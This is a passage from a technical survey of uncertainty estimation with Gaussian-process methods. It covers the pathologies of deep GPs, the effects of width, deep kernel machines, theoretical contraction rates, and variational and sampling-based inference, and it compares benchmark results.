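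Liu and colleagues reply that the features may reshape distances as long as they do not erase them. They define distance awareness using a meaningful distance, such as how much two sentences differ in meaning, and treat it as a distorted version of the surface distance. Suppose the meaningful distance between any two inputs is at most $R$ times their pixel distance. If the network keeps at least a fraction $L_1$ of every pixel distance, it also keeps at least $L_1/R$ of every meaningful distance. It can therefore shrink a change in brightness and stretch a change in the informative patch, but it cannot give the same features to two images that differ in meaning.

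The argument is valid, but the guarantee is weak. With 16 blocks, $a=0.5$ and $R=10$, the guaranteed fraction of the distance between inputs is only 0.0000015, and with a norm limit of 6 nothing is guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues also give a second argument, which doesn't need a strict bound. They argue that ordinary training stretches the few directions that separate the classes and flattens the rest, and that limiting the weights moderates both effects. They don't want to preserve distances exactly anyway, because a classifier has to discard some information to generalize. The benefit of moderation therefore has to be tested empirically, and the bacteria results support it better than the CIFAR-10 results do.

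Data augmentation is a more direct way to teach a network which differences matter. AugMix, a standard method, trains on randomly altered copies of each image that keep the same label. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the ECE on corrupted images of a GP layer without spectral normalization from 0.100 to 0.028 and raised its AUROC on SVHN from 0.964 to 0.978. Adding spectral normalization gave 0.026 and 0.976. The gain on corrupted images is partly due to their similarity to the altered training images. Unlike spectral normalization, augmentation also requires knowing which changes preserve the label, and such knowledge is scarce for DNA sequences.

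In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained SNGP on microscope images of white blood cells. SNGP's uncertainty separated these images from six other medical datasets with AUROCs of 0.971 to 1.000, while an ordinary network's AUROCs ranged from 0.386 to 0.957 depending on the dataset. Meleti and Nirschl did not test the GP layer without spectral normalization, so the gain could again come mostly from the output layer.

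They also trained SNGP on brain tissue with amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. On a second plaque dataset with the same class labels, it scored 0.448, below chance and slightly below the ordinary network's 0.464. Meleti and Nirschl attribute this to how similar the two datasets are. Low uncertainty on the second dataset is appropriate if the classifier still labels the plaques correctly, but dangerous if small differences in how the images were made cause errors.

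## Stacking Gaussian process layers: what depth and width do

A deep GP represents the uncertainty about features that standard DKL leaves out, because every layer that computes features is itself a random function. With $L$ layers, the model is

$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x)))$$

and each $f_\ell$ has a GP prior. A layer can have several outputs, each with its own independent GP, and the number of outputs is the layer's width. Teckentrup also describes a variant in which each layer sets the lengthscale of the next one instead of supplying its inputs.

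### Two layers

Take a hidden function $h$ and an outer function $g$, both with squared-exponential kernels of unit lengthscale and variance, and let $f(x)=g(h(x))$. If $h$ were known, the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ would be jointly Gaussian with correlation

$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{(h(x)-h(x'))^2}{2}\right)$$

But $h$ is random, so $\rho$ is random too, and the prior is a mixture of Gaussians with different correlations. A single output $f(x)$ is still standard Gaussian, but the difference between two outputs is not Gaussian. For inputs 1 apart, the fourth moment of this difference is twice that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The function usually changes little between the two inputs and occasionally changes a lot.

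The same mechanism lets one function be smooth in one region and abrupt in another. Suppose $h$ rises by 0.1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, then by 3 between $x=1$ and $x=1.2$. The outputs at 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.995, while those at 1 and 1.2 have a correlation of 0.011, so $f$ can jump between 1 and 1.2. A single squared-exponential GP would need a lengthscale of 10 to match the first correlation, and the second correlation would then be 0.9998.

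Teckentrup shows the benefit on an image with sharp edges, using a two-layer model whose first layer sets the lengthscale at each point. The two-layer model's largest errors in brightness were roughly 0.06, compared with 0.08 for a single GP with a short lengthscale and 0.20 for one with a long lengthscale.

### Far from the data

Stacking layers also changes the prediction far from the data. Suppose the two-layer model has one noise-free observation $y$ and must predict at an input so distant that the hidden values at the two inputs are independent. Both hidden values come from the same standard Gaussian, so they are often close together. The average correlation between the two outputs is therefore $1/\sqrt{3}\approx 0.577$, whereas in a plain GP it would be zero.

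| Observation $y$ | Plain GP, mean and variance | Two-layer GP, mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.553 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.577 and 0.667 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1.155 and 1.008 |

The variance now depends on the observed value, so a surprising output can widen the error bars, which is impossible in a plain GP with fixed hyperparameters. But the prediction no longer returns to the prior, however far the input is from the data. A deep GP can therefore lose one of the main attractions of a GP even with exact inference.

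### The pathology of depth

More layers make this worse. In one dimension, the chain rule makes the slope of the whole function a product of one slope per layer. With unit lengthscale and variance, these slopes are independent standard Gaussians. For one of them, $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\log|s| = -\tfrac12(\gamma+\log 2) = -0.635$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The typical slope therefore shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-0.635)=0.53$ per layer, to 0.042 after five layers and 0.0017 after ten. The mean squared slope stays at 1, because rare and extremely steep stretches make up for the flat ones. A typical draw from the ten-layer prior is almost constant, with a few sudden jumps.

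David Duvenaud and colleagues described this pathology in 2014 and showed that when layers have several outputs, a very deep composition varies along only one direction around each input. If nearly all functions in the prior are constant, one accurate observation determines the output almost everywhere, so the variance stays near zero even far from the data.

In 2018, Matthew Dunlop and colleagues proved that the prior collapses to constant functions if the lengthscale is long enough. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026), in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?*, found the exact threshold for squared-exponential layers with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs:

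$$r_c(d) = \sqrt{2}\,\exp\left(\tfrac12\psi(d/2)\right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

| Width $d$ | Exact threshold | Earlier threshold, $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 10 |

When the lengthscale is above the threshold, the outputs for any two inputs converge as layers are added. Kozdoba and Mannor proved that below the threshold, the prior avoids this collapse and approaches a limit that is neither constant nor Gaussian.

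However, the range of useful lengthscales is narrow in high dimensions. At $d=100$ and 90% of the threshold, the outputs in their simulations looked like independent Gaussian draws, which would make one observation almost useless for predicting another. Visible structure appeared only above about 99% of the threshold, for lengthscales between 9.85 and 9.95. These results are for stacks of hundreds of layers, so they are more of a concern for extremely deep models than for the two or three layers people normally use.

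The collapse also depends on how the layers connect. *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) studies networks in which a GP can take inputs from several earlier GPs. For one choice of kernel settings, a simple chain meets the paper's condition for local collapse, but a network whose nodes have two parents may not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still collapse.

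### Two repairs

Duvenaud and colleagues proposed feeding the original input to every layer, so that $f_{\ell+1}(x)=g(f_\ell(x),x)$. If the previous layer's output has slope $s$, the new slope is $as+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussians. For a given $s$, the new slope has variance $1+s^2$, so its typical size can't fall below that of a single layer.

In 2017, Hugh Salimbeni and Marc Deisenroth instead gave the inner layers linear mean functions. In the simplest case, a layer adds a GP to its input, much as a residual block adds a learned correction. Each layer then multiplies the slope by $1+\sigma a$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the GP's slope and $a$ is a standard normal variable. The typical slope after ten layers is 0.95 with $\sigma=0.1$ but 0.12 with $\sigma=1$, so this method works well only when each layer's correction is small.

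Both repairs also restore the return to the prior. If the hidden layer in the two-layer example adds a GP to its input, the outputs at two inputs a large distance $\Delta$ apart have an average correlation of about $0.577\exp(-\Delta^2/6)$, which is 0.04 at $\Delta=4$ and keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. Feeding the original input to the second layer also works, because that layer's kernel then depends directly on the distance between inputs.

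A few layers seem to be enough in practice. Teckentrup reports the following errors for reconstructing a function from noisy measurements, using layers that control each other's lengthscales.

| Measurements | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1310 | 0.1260 | 0.1279 |
| 1,024 | 0.0856 | 0.0813 | 0.0681 |

The third layer helped only with the larger dataset. Dunlop and colleagues proved that, for this kind of deep GP, the prior approaches a fixed distribution exponentially fast as layers are added, so additional layers eventually change almost nothing. Kozdoba and Mannor point out that this proof does not apply to deep GPs built by composing functions.

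### Width makes the model Gaussian again

Suppose the hidden layer has $N$ outputs and the outer kernel uses the squared distance between hidden vectors, divided by $N$. This scaled squared distance is an average of $N$ independent terms, so its variance shrinks as $N$ grows. The table continues the two-layer example for inputs 1 apart.

| Hidden outputs | Mean correlation | Standard deviation of correlation | Fourth moment of the output difference, relative to a Gaussian |
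|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.748 | 0.252 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.113 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| Infinite | 0.675 | 0 | 1 |

At infinite width the correlation is a fixed number, and the deep GP becomes a single GP with a fixed kernel. A neural network with random weights and infinitely wide layers also becomes a GP, called a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Its kernel depends on the architecture but not on the labels, so the model cannot learn features. The neural tangent kernel, which describes training by gradient descent, comes from a different limit of wide networks.

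The limit changes if some layers stay narrow. Castillo and Randrianarisoa (2024) note in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* that a network with fixed-width layers between infinitely wide ones converges to a deep GP. Each wide part becomes a GP, and the narrow layers (bottlenecks) pass random features from one GP to the next.

Geoff Pleiss and John Cunningham argued in 2021 that extra width can therefore make predictions worse. In an ordinary network, width also adds capacity, which can hide this harm. A deep GP with one output per layer can already represent very complicated functions, so researchers can use deep GPs to study the effect of width separately from that of capacity. Pleiss and Cunningham proved that the posterior's features depend less on the data as width grows, and found that test performance peaked at a width of one or two. Their analysis of the tails agrees with the calculations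 above that depth makes the prior less Gaussian and width makes it more Gaussian. The result concerns models with a Gaussian prior or the equivalent penalty on weights, so it does not show that all wide networks stop learning features.

### Deep kernel machines

Deep kernel machines, which Adam Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, keep the infinite width but change the limit. They work with the Gram matrix at each layer, which holds the inner products between the feature vectors of all pairs of examples:

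$$G^\ell = \frac{1}{N_\ell}F^\ell(F^\ell)^\top$$

Layer $\ell$ has features $F^\ell$, width $N_\ell$ and Gram matrix $G^\ell$. In the ordinary infinite-width limit, the prior's penalty on changes in $G^\ell$ grows with width, while the evidence from the labels stays the same. The prior therefore determines each Gram matrix, which equals the kernel matrix computed from the layer below, $G^\ell = K(G^{\ell-1})$. A deep kernel machine strengthens the likelihood in proportion to the width, so the labels can still change the representation.

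Training treats the Gram matrices as parameters and maximizes

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid G^L) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nu_\ell\,\text{KL}\left[\mathcal{N}(0,G^\ell)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,K(G^{\ell-1}))\right]$$

The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalizes departures from the fixed kernel, with a strength $\nu_\ell$ for each layer. If the kernel gives two inputs a correlation of 0.6 and $\nu_\ell=1$, lowering the correlation to 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.11, and raising it to 0.9 adds 0.33. The penalty grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so it counteracts the kind of collapse that the DKL objective can encourage.

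Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, adapted the method to images and varied the penalty on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty strength $\nu$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Infinite (fixed kernel) | 53.7% |
| 100 | 71.1% |
| 1 | 87.9% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% |
| 0 | 89.8% |

The 36-point difference between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the value of learned representations. Full fixed-kernel methods reach 91.2%, but these models use inducing points, and a fixed kernel evidently works badly with so few of them. Learning the Gram matrices probably also compensates for this approximation. The most accurate models used little or no penalty, so they have only weak protection against collapse.

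With more inducing points and longer training, accuracy rose to 92.7%. Training took about 77 hours on one GPU, whereas computing a fixed convolutional kernel exactly takes 316 to 508 hours on an older GPU. In the same comparison, the best convolutional deep GP with explicit features reached only 76.2%, so nearly all of a deep kernel machine's success on images comes from a model that replaces distributions over features with single estimates.

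The later version, which reached 94.5%, counters overfitting with stochastic kernel regularization. During training, it replaces each learned Gram matrix among inducing points with a random matrix whose mean is the learned one. Removing this noise lowered accuracy to 93.7%. The model does not use the noise for prediction, so the noise does not capture uncertainty about the representation.

### What uncertainty survives the limit

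A deep kernel machine still has a GP in its last layer, with a posterior mean and covariance. It averages class probabilities over samples from that GP. As in DKL, only the last layer represents uncertainty.

Milsom and colleagues measured the quality of the model's probabilities by negative log-likelihood (NLL). They trained ordinary networks of the same architecture with Adam (adding weight decay on CIFAR-100) and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

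| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel machine, 2023 | 92.7% | 0.650 | 72.1% | 2.055 |
| Deep kernel machine, 2024 | 94.5% | 0.361 | 75.3% | 1.465 |
| Network, Adam | 94.6% | 1.300 | 74.1% | 1.918 |
| Network, SGD | 95.4% | 0.211 | 79.4% | 0.889 |

The paper describes the deep kernel machine's uncertainty as better than the Adam-trained network's, and its NLL is indeed better. But the SGD-trained network does better still on both measures, even though it has no distribution over functions. Training the deep kernel machine for 1,200 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 200 raised its accuracy from 93.5% to about 94.5% but worsened its NLL from 0.261 to 0.361, which suggests growing overconfidence.

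These results provide little evidence about uncertainty on unfamiliar images. The main experiments also omit calibration error and joint predictions. To save memory, the program stores only the diagonal of the Gram matrix for test images, so it discards the covariances that joint predictions need. Milsom and colleagues did not test the models on ImageNet.

Deep kernel processes avoid the single estimate by keeping a probability distribution over the Gram matrices. One way to do this at infinite width is to give the network's weights a prior with infinite variance, so that a few very large weights keep the kernel random. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) tested this on three small regression datasets. The method's 90% intervals contained close to 90% of the test outputs on all three, which the competing methods' intervals did not do consistently.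 However, fitting the 506-point Boston dataset took over six hours, compared with about two minutes for an ordinary GP. The evidence that keeping uncertainty about the representation helps comes from datasets roughly a hundredth the size of CIFAR-10.

### Where depth provably helps

Statisticians compare priors by how quickly the posterior concentrates around the true function as the number of observations $n$ grows. Suppose the true function is a composition whose layer $i$ uses components with smoothness $\beta_i$ (roughly, the number of derivatives), each depending on at most $t_i$ variables. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible error in the worst case shrinks as

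$$\max_i\; n^{-\frac{\alpha_i\beta_i}{2\alpha_i\beta_i+t_i}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \prod_{l>i}\min(\beta_l,1)$$

The exponent depends on the number of variables in each component, not on the total number of inputs. For example, a general function of ten inputs with smoothness 2 has a rate of $n^{-1/7}$. If the function is instead a sum of ten one-variable functions passed through another one-variable function, the rate is $n^{-2/5}$. Ignoring constants, a million observations give errors of 0.14 and 0.004, respectively.

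*On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* (Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber, 2022) proves that no single mean-zero GP, whatever its kernel, can reach the faster rate for functions of this second kind, known as generalized additive functions. The GP's rate is slower by a factor that grows as a power of $n$.

Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*, showed that a deep GP can reach the best rate up to logarithmic factors. Their prior differs a lot from those used in practice, because it assigns a probability to every possible composition structure and heavily penalizes large ones. It also restricts each layer to sufficiently smooth functions, since unrestricted compositions can behave wildly. They call the method a proof of concept because searching over structures and enforcing these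 restrictions would take too much computation.

Castillo and Randrianarisoa studied a prior closer to practice, which keeps all connections but gives each input of each GP its own random lengthscale. The prior favours both very long lengthscales, which make the function almost constant in that input, and very short ones, which allow rapid variation. The model can therefore ignore irrelevant inputs without an explicit search. It achieves nearly the best rate even if the chosen depth and width are larger than necessary.

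That result is consistent with the pathology of depth, because the lengthscales are random instead of fixed, the prior limits every layer's output to the range from −1 to 1, and a rate does not determine the size of the constant in front of it. Most of the theorems also use a likelihood raised to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight. The ordinary posterior has the same guarantees if the model includes a particular prior on the noise variance.

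Most proofs that deep GPs have an advantage over single GPs concern regression. *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) extends these results to problems where the unknown function is observed only indirectly, and proves that certain single-GP priors converge more slowly on such problems. For classification, *Posterior contraction rates for constrained deep Gaussian processes in density estimation* (2021) establishes the first contraction rates for deep GPs, but leaves to future work whether they have an advantage over single GPs on compositional functions.

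### Whether credible sets cover the truth

A fast rate does not guarantee reliable error bars. A credible set is a region that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is how often it contains the true function over repeated datasets. If the posterior mean is typically wrong by 0.2 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.05, a 95% interval of about ±0.1 usually misses the truth. The error and the standard deviation could both shrink at the best possible rate without improving the coverage.

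Even a single GP's credible sets can fail to cover the true function. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, proved that a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel, with its lengthscale chosen by marginal likelihood, gives overconfident credible sets for a large class of true functions. Enlarging the sets by a logarithmic factor restores coverage under extra conditions on the function.

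Approximate inference has a similar limitation. According to *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2022), variational credible sets cover functions at least as smooth as the prior assumes, but may fail to cover rougher ones. A deep GP's flexible lengthscales might reduce this mismatch in smoothness, but its posterior is much harder to analyse. Castillo and Randrianarisoa leave the coverage of deep GPs as an open question, though they expect a positive result to be possible only for functions that satisfy additional structural conditions.

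Experiments on noisy test data cannot easily settle the question. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) tests prediction intervals at five levels, from 50% to 99%, on seven small or medium regression datasets. It estimates the noise variance as the variance of the training errors minus the average epistemic variance, subject to a lower limit. Unless the estimate reaches that limit, the average total variance is the same whether most of it comes from noise or from uncertainty about the function. The intervals can then contain the right share of noisy outputs even if the credible sets for the function are far too narrow.

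## Fitting a deep Gaussian process to data

A single GP with Gaussian noise has a closed-form posterior because the observations and the function's values are jointly Gaussian. In a deep GP the hidden values are unknown too, and they enter the next layer through its kernel. Take a model with two layers, and write $X$ for the training inputs, $\mathbf{h}$ for the hidden values at those inputs and $\mathbf{f}$ for the outputs. The marginal likelihood is then

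$$p(\mathbf{y}) = \iint p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{f})\,p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{h})\,p(\mathbf{h}\mid X)\,d\mathbf{f}\,d\mathbf{h}$$

Each layer's distribution is Gaussian in its own outputs, but $p(\mathbf{f}\mid\mathbf{h})$ depends on $\mathbf{h}$ through the inverse and determinant of a kernel matrix. The integral therefore has no closed form, and neither does the posterior, whose normalizing constant is the same integral. Even with a single hidden function and a thousand training points, the integral is over a thousand hidden values.

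Damianou and Lawrence's original method gave every hidden value of every training point its own independent Gaussian. For ten million examples and one hidden layer with 28 outputs, that means 560 million means and variances. In *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017) found that optimizing the original method's objective tended to leave layers with almost no signal relative to their noise. Their method, usually called DSVI, became the standard.

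### Doubly stochastic variational inference

DSVI applies the sparse variational GP (SVGP) to every layer and connects the layers by sampling:

1. Give each layer $M$ inducing points with function values $U_\ell$, and a Gaussian $q(U_\ell)=\mathcal{N}(m_\ell,S_\ell)$ that is independent of the other layers' Gaussians.
2. For a batch of training inputs, compute the mean and variance of each first-layer output with the single-layer SVGP formulas.
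3. Draw a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for each output, and set the hidden value to the mean plus $\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation.
4. Use the hidden values as inputs to the next layer, and repeat until the last layer.
5. Compute the expected log-probability of each label under the last layer's mean and variance, scale the batch total up to the full dataset, and subtract a penalty for each layer.
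6. Adjust the inducing points, the Gaussians and the kernel settings along the gradient.

The objective is the single-layer ELBO with one penalty per layer:

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y_i\mid f_L(x_i))\right]-\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{KL}\left[q(U_\ell)\,\|\,p(U_\ell)\right]$$

"Doubly stochastic" refers to the random batches and the random draws in step 3. Neither biases the gradient.

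To illustrate prediction, suppose both layers are copies of the single-inducing-point model from earlier. At $x=2$, the first layer has a mean of 0.259 and a variance of 0.901. A draw of $\varepsilon=1$ gives a hidden value of 1.208, from which the second layer predicts a mean of 0.622 and a variance of 0.431. A draw of $\varepsilon=-1$ gives a hidden value of $-0.690$, from which it predicts a mean of 0.394 and a variance of 0.772. An equal mixture of the two predictions has a mean of 0.508 and a variance of 0.614, most of which comes from the second layer. In practice one uses more draws, and the resulting mixture of Gaussians can be skewed or have several peaks.

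Sampling takes little computation because each input's hidden value depends only on the same input's value in the layer below. This avoids building a covariance matrix over the whole batch. Joint predictions take more computation because the hidden values of several test inputs must come from the same sampled functions.

Most of the computation in a training step is proportional to the product of the batch size, $M^2$ and the total number of outputs across layers. With 256 examples per batch, $M = 100$ inducing points and five layers for a problem with 28 inputs (113 outputs in all), this is about 290 million operations. Salimbeni and Deisenroth measured 0.069 seconds per step for five layers on a GPU, compared with 0.11 seconds for a single layer with 500 inducing points.

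The deeper models were also more accurate. Each layer of the deep models in the table has 100 inducing points. AUC is the same ranking score as AUROC. The HIGGS task is to pick out simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson.

| Task | Training examples | Score | One layer, 500 inducing points | Two layers | Deepest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journey times | 1 billion | Root mean squared error | 330.7 | 281.4 | 266.4 (5 layers) |
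| Rectangle images | 12,000 | Accuracy | 76.4% | 77.3% | 77.9% (4 layers) |
| MNIST digits | 60,000 | Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.06% | 98.11% (3 layers) |
| HIGGS | 9.9 million | AUC | 0.794 | 0.830 | 0.846 (5 layers) |

On eight smaller regression datasets, the five-layer model had the best test likelihood on five and roughly matched a single GP on the other three. It showed no sign of overfitting, unlike DKL, whose network adds millions of kernel parameters where a deep GP adds a few per layer. But an ordinary five-layer network reached 0.885 on HIGGS, well ahead of the deep GP.

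### Why the inner layers become deterministic

Salimbeni and Deisenroth describe DSVI as not forcing the layers to be independent, which is true of the hidden values but not of the functions. A sampled hidden value affects every layer above it. However, Step 1 gives each layer's inducing values a separate distribution, so the approximate posterior draws each layer's function independently.

A deep GP with two linear layers shows the consequence. Let $h(x)=ax$ and $g(h)=bh$, with standard Gaussian priors on the slopes $a$ and $b$, and suppose we observe only $f(1)=1$, with very little noise. The observation determines the product $ab$ but not the individual slopes, since $a=2$ and $b=0.5$ fit as well as $a=b=1$. Among positive slopes, the exact posterior for $a$ has a standard deviation of about 0.48.

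A factorized posterior cannot represent this dependence between the slopes. If it allowed both slopes to be 2 or 0.5, it would sometimes combine 2 with 2 and predict 4 instead of 1. The factorized Gaussian that maximizes the ELBO avoids these mismatches by giving each slope a variance equal to the noise variance. If the noise standard deviation is 0.01, each slope's standard deviation is also 0.01, which is nearly fifty times too small.

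Ustyuzhaninov, Kazlauskaite and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, make the same argument for general GP layers. If a layer's input has variance $v$, its output has a variance of approximately

$$\sigma_\ell^2 + v\,(\mu_\ell')^2$$

where $\sigma_\ell^2$ is the layer's own variance and $\mu_\ell'$ is the slope of its mean. (A further term vanishes as inducing points fill the relevant range.) Any spread in an inner layer therefore widens the output unless the next layer is flat. When the observations have little noise, the ELBO penalizes this heavily, so training removes the spread.

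They tested this on a small one-dimensional problem with a two-layer model. Under DSVI, the first layer's variance at $x=0$ was 0.000002. A method that lets the second layer adapt to the first increased this variance about a thousandfold, to 0.0022, and raised the ELBO from 13.4 to 36.3. For the same model, a higher ELBO means a closer approximation to the true posterior, so the near-deterministic layers were probably an artefact of DSVI's approximation.

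A deep GP with deterministic inner layers is a single GP on top of a fixed learned transformation, which is essentially DKL with a different feature extractor. This matters for uncertainty because inner functions that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere, and the fitted model keeps only one of them. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues accept that it may not matter to someone who only wants a high marginal likelihood. Noisy data can leave some variance in the inner layers, which they attribute to observation noise spread through the layers. In the linear example, too, each slope's variance equals the noise variance.

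### Letting the layers depend on each other

The most direct fix is to use a joint Gaussian over the inducing values of all $L$ layers. In the test by Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues, this raised the first layer's variance only to 0.00004. A Gaussian poorly describes a relationship like $b=1/a$, and sampling from the joint distribution takes time proportional to $L^3M^3$.

Their more successful method places inducing inputs only at the bottom of the stack and passes them through the layers with the data, so the sampled outputs of one layer become the inducing locations of the next. In the linear example, if the first slope is 2, the inducing input at 1 reaches the second layer as 2. The second layer learns to map 2 to 1, so its slope is 0.5. If the first slope is 0.5, the second becomes 2. A closely related approach is called *global inducing points*. *Global inducing point variational posteriors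 for Bayesian neural networks* (2020) repeated the comparison. Global inducing points gave broad distributions over both layers' functions, whereas separate inducing points for each layer again gave a nearly deterministic result.

The drawback is extra computation, because the inducing locations change with every sample and the program cannot reuse one factorization of the kernel matrix. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues give the time for their version as order $LnM^3$, compared with $LnM^2$ for DSVI with one output per layer. With 100 inducing points, this could be a hundredfold increase, although sharing samples across a batch would reduce it.

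Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which Marton Havasi and colleagues applied to deep GPs in 2018, samples from the posterior instead of approximating it with a Gaussian. As *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) explains, the method treats the inducing values as the position of a moving particle. The gradient of the log posterior, estimated from a batch, accelerates the particle, while friction and added noise keep it exploring. Positions saved along the way serve as posterior samples, which can follow a distribution of any shape, including one with dependence between layers. The method never needs a pass through the full dataset to accept or reject a step.

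SGHMC takes many steps to explore the posterior, and its step size, friction and noise estimate all need tuning. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found the existing implementation so unstable that they left its marginal likelihood estimates out of their comparison.

Importance weighting instead narrows the gap between the ELBO and the marginal likelihood. Suppose two draws of a hidden variable give a label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary ELBO averages their logarithms, which gives −1.20. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives −0.69, a tighter bound. *Deep Gaussian Processes with Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2019) uses this idea in models whose predictions at a single input can be far from Gaussian. Each additional draw adds computation, and the tighter bound does not by itself link the functions of different layers. The paper's SGHMC runs also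 differ from the original ones in starting lengthscales, learning rates and optimizers, so rankings of these methods depend partly on tuning.

### Diffusion through the inducing values

The newest methods generate inducing values for all the layers the way diffusion models generate images, by gradually transforming random noise. Denoising diffusion variational inference (DDVI, 2024) starts from Gaussian noise and takes a series of small steps. A neural network computes the direction of each step, and the method adds fresh noise. The final values are a sample from the approximate posterior, which need not be Gaussian or independent across layers. The ELBO gains a term that penalizes the path for departing from a simple reference process.

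In *Diffusion Bridge Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start the diffusion steps closer to the posterior. Their method, DBVI, uses a second network to compute a starting mean from each layer's inducing locations. Using these locations instead of the training data as input keeps the network small and its output the right size.

The next table compares DBVI with earlier methods. Implicit posterior variational inference (IPVI) trains a neural network to produce posterior samples through an adversarial game, which can be unstable. The SUSY task is to detect simulated supersymmetric particles. The full SUSY dataset has 5.5 million examples and the full HIGGS dataset has 11 million. Xu and colleagues held out 10% of each for testing.

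| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 4 layers | Time per iteration on CIFAR-10 | SUSY AUC, 5 layers | HIGGS AUC, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVI | 91.79% | 0.66 s | 0.878 | 0.846 |
| IPVI | 93.52% | 0.78 s | 0.883 | 0.852 |
| SGHMC | 92.94% | 8.61 s | 0.884 | 0.853 |
| DDVI | 95.56% | 0.69 s | 0.886 | 0.857 |
| DBVI | 95.68% | 0.74 s | 0.889 | 0.859 |

DBVI is the most accurate in every column, though its lead over DDVI is small. It takes only about 12% longer per iteration than DSVI. On HIGGS it closes about a third of the gap between DSVI and the ordinary network's 0.885, and on SUSY it exceeds the 0.876 of the deep network in the same early benchmark.

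The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence about whether a deep GP can learn visual features, because its inputs were features from ResNet-20, a small convolutional network that had already done most of the image processing. Kaiming He and colleagues reported 91.25% for ResNet-20 alone in 2015, close to the DSVI figure. A four-point gain from a better posterior over the same features would be surprisingly large, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary output layer on those features as a baseline.

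The baselines may also be weak in places. Three-layer DSVI scored 97.17% on MNIST in these experiments, although Salimbeni and Deisenroth had reached 98.11% with fewer inducing points. DBVI's 99.02% beats both, but its lead over the earlier result is 0.91 percentage points rather than 1.85.

The image tests measured accuracy and time, but not calibration or behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Reconstructing photographs of a face with 75% of the pixels missing was a better test of uncertainty, and DBVI achieved an NLL of 1.12 on it, compared with 1.49 for DSVI. DBVI also had the lowest NLL overall across ten regression datasets. None of these scores measures how much uncertainty remains in the inner layers.

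### Images without a neural front end

A deep GP on raw pixels faces the problem that a plain GP does: its first layer compares whole images pixel by pixel. Mark van der Wilk, Carl Rasmussen and James Hensman proposed convolutional GPs in 2017 to avoid this. They place a GP on small patches and add up its responses across the image, $f(x)=\sum_p g(x^{[p]})$, where $x^{[p]}$ is patch $p$. The resulting kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other:

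$$k(x,x')=\sum_{p}\sum_{p'}k_g(x^{[p]},x'^{[p']})$$

An object produces similar patches wherever it appears in an image, so two images of it can have a high kernel value even if its position differs. A 28-by-28 image has 576 patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so computing the kernel value between two images takes 331,776 patch comparisons. If the inducing points are patches, computing the kernel value between an image and an inducing point takes only 576.

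In 2018, Kenneth Blomqvist and colleagues stacked convolutional GP layers. Each hidden layer applies its GP to every patch and arranges the outputs as a new image for the next layer, much as a convolutional network does. In 2020, Vincent Dutordoir and colleagues relaxed the assumption that a patch should be treated the same way wherever it appears, using a kernel that also compares the patches' positions. The model learns how much position matters by maximizing the marginal likelihood bound.

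These models learn their features entirely with GPs but remain far less accurate than neural networks. The best convolutional deep GP in Milsom and colleagues' comparison scored 76.2% on CIFAR-10, nearly 20 points below DBVI with ResNet-20 features. The gap narrows on easier images, where DBVI reached 99.10% on MNIST and 91.07% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, apparently from the pixels alone.

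### Losing the warning between layers

Even a deep GP with good features can fail to detect that an input is unfamiliar. In a zero-mean first layer, an input far from the data gets a hidden mean of 0 and the full prior variance. The variance clearly indicates that the input is unfamiliar, but the second layer's kernel receives only values sampled from that distribution, and 0 is often an ordinary hidden value.

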